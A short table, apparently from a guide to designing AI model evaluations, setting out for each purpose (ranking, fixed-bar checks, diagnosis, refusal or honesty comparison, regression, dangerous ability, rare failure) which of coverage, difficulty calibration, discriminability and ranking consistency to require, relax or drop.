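| Use | Coverage | Difficulty calibration | Discriminability | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models by ability | Require | Require, at the level of the models compared | Require | Require |
| Checking a fixed bar | Require | Relax: include cases near the bar and any that every model must pass | Require near the bar | Drop, but require the same verdict on a fresh set |
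| Diagnosing weaknesses | Require, with several cases of each kind | Relax | Relax | Drop |
| Comparing refusal, honesty or privacy | Require, including cases where the opposite behaviour is correct | Relax: keep essential cases that all models pass | Require, whichever models do better | Require stability, but drop the capability order |
| Regression suite | Require for essential tasks and past failures | Drop: aim for nearly 100% | Relax: a broken version must fail | Drop |
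| Dangerous ability | Require for the main routes to harm | Drop, but prove that each task is possible | Relax: add easier versions | Drop while all models score near zero |
| Rare failure | Require a representative sample of use | Drop | Drop, and report an upper bound | Drop |
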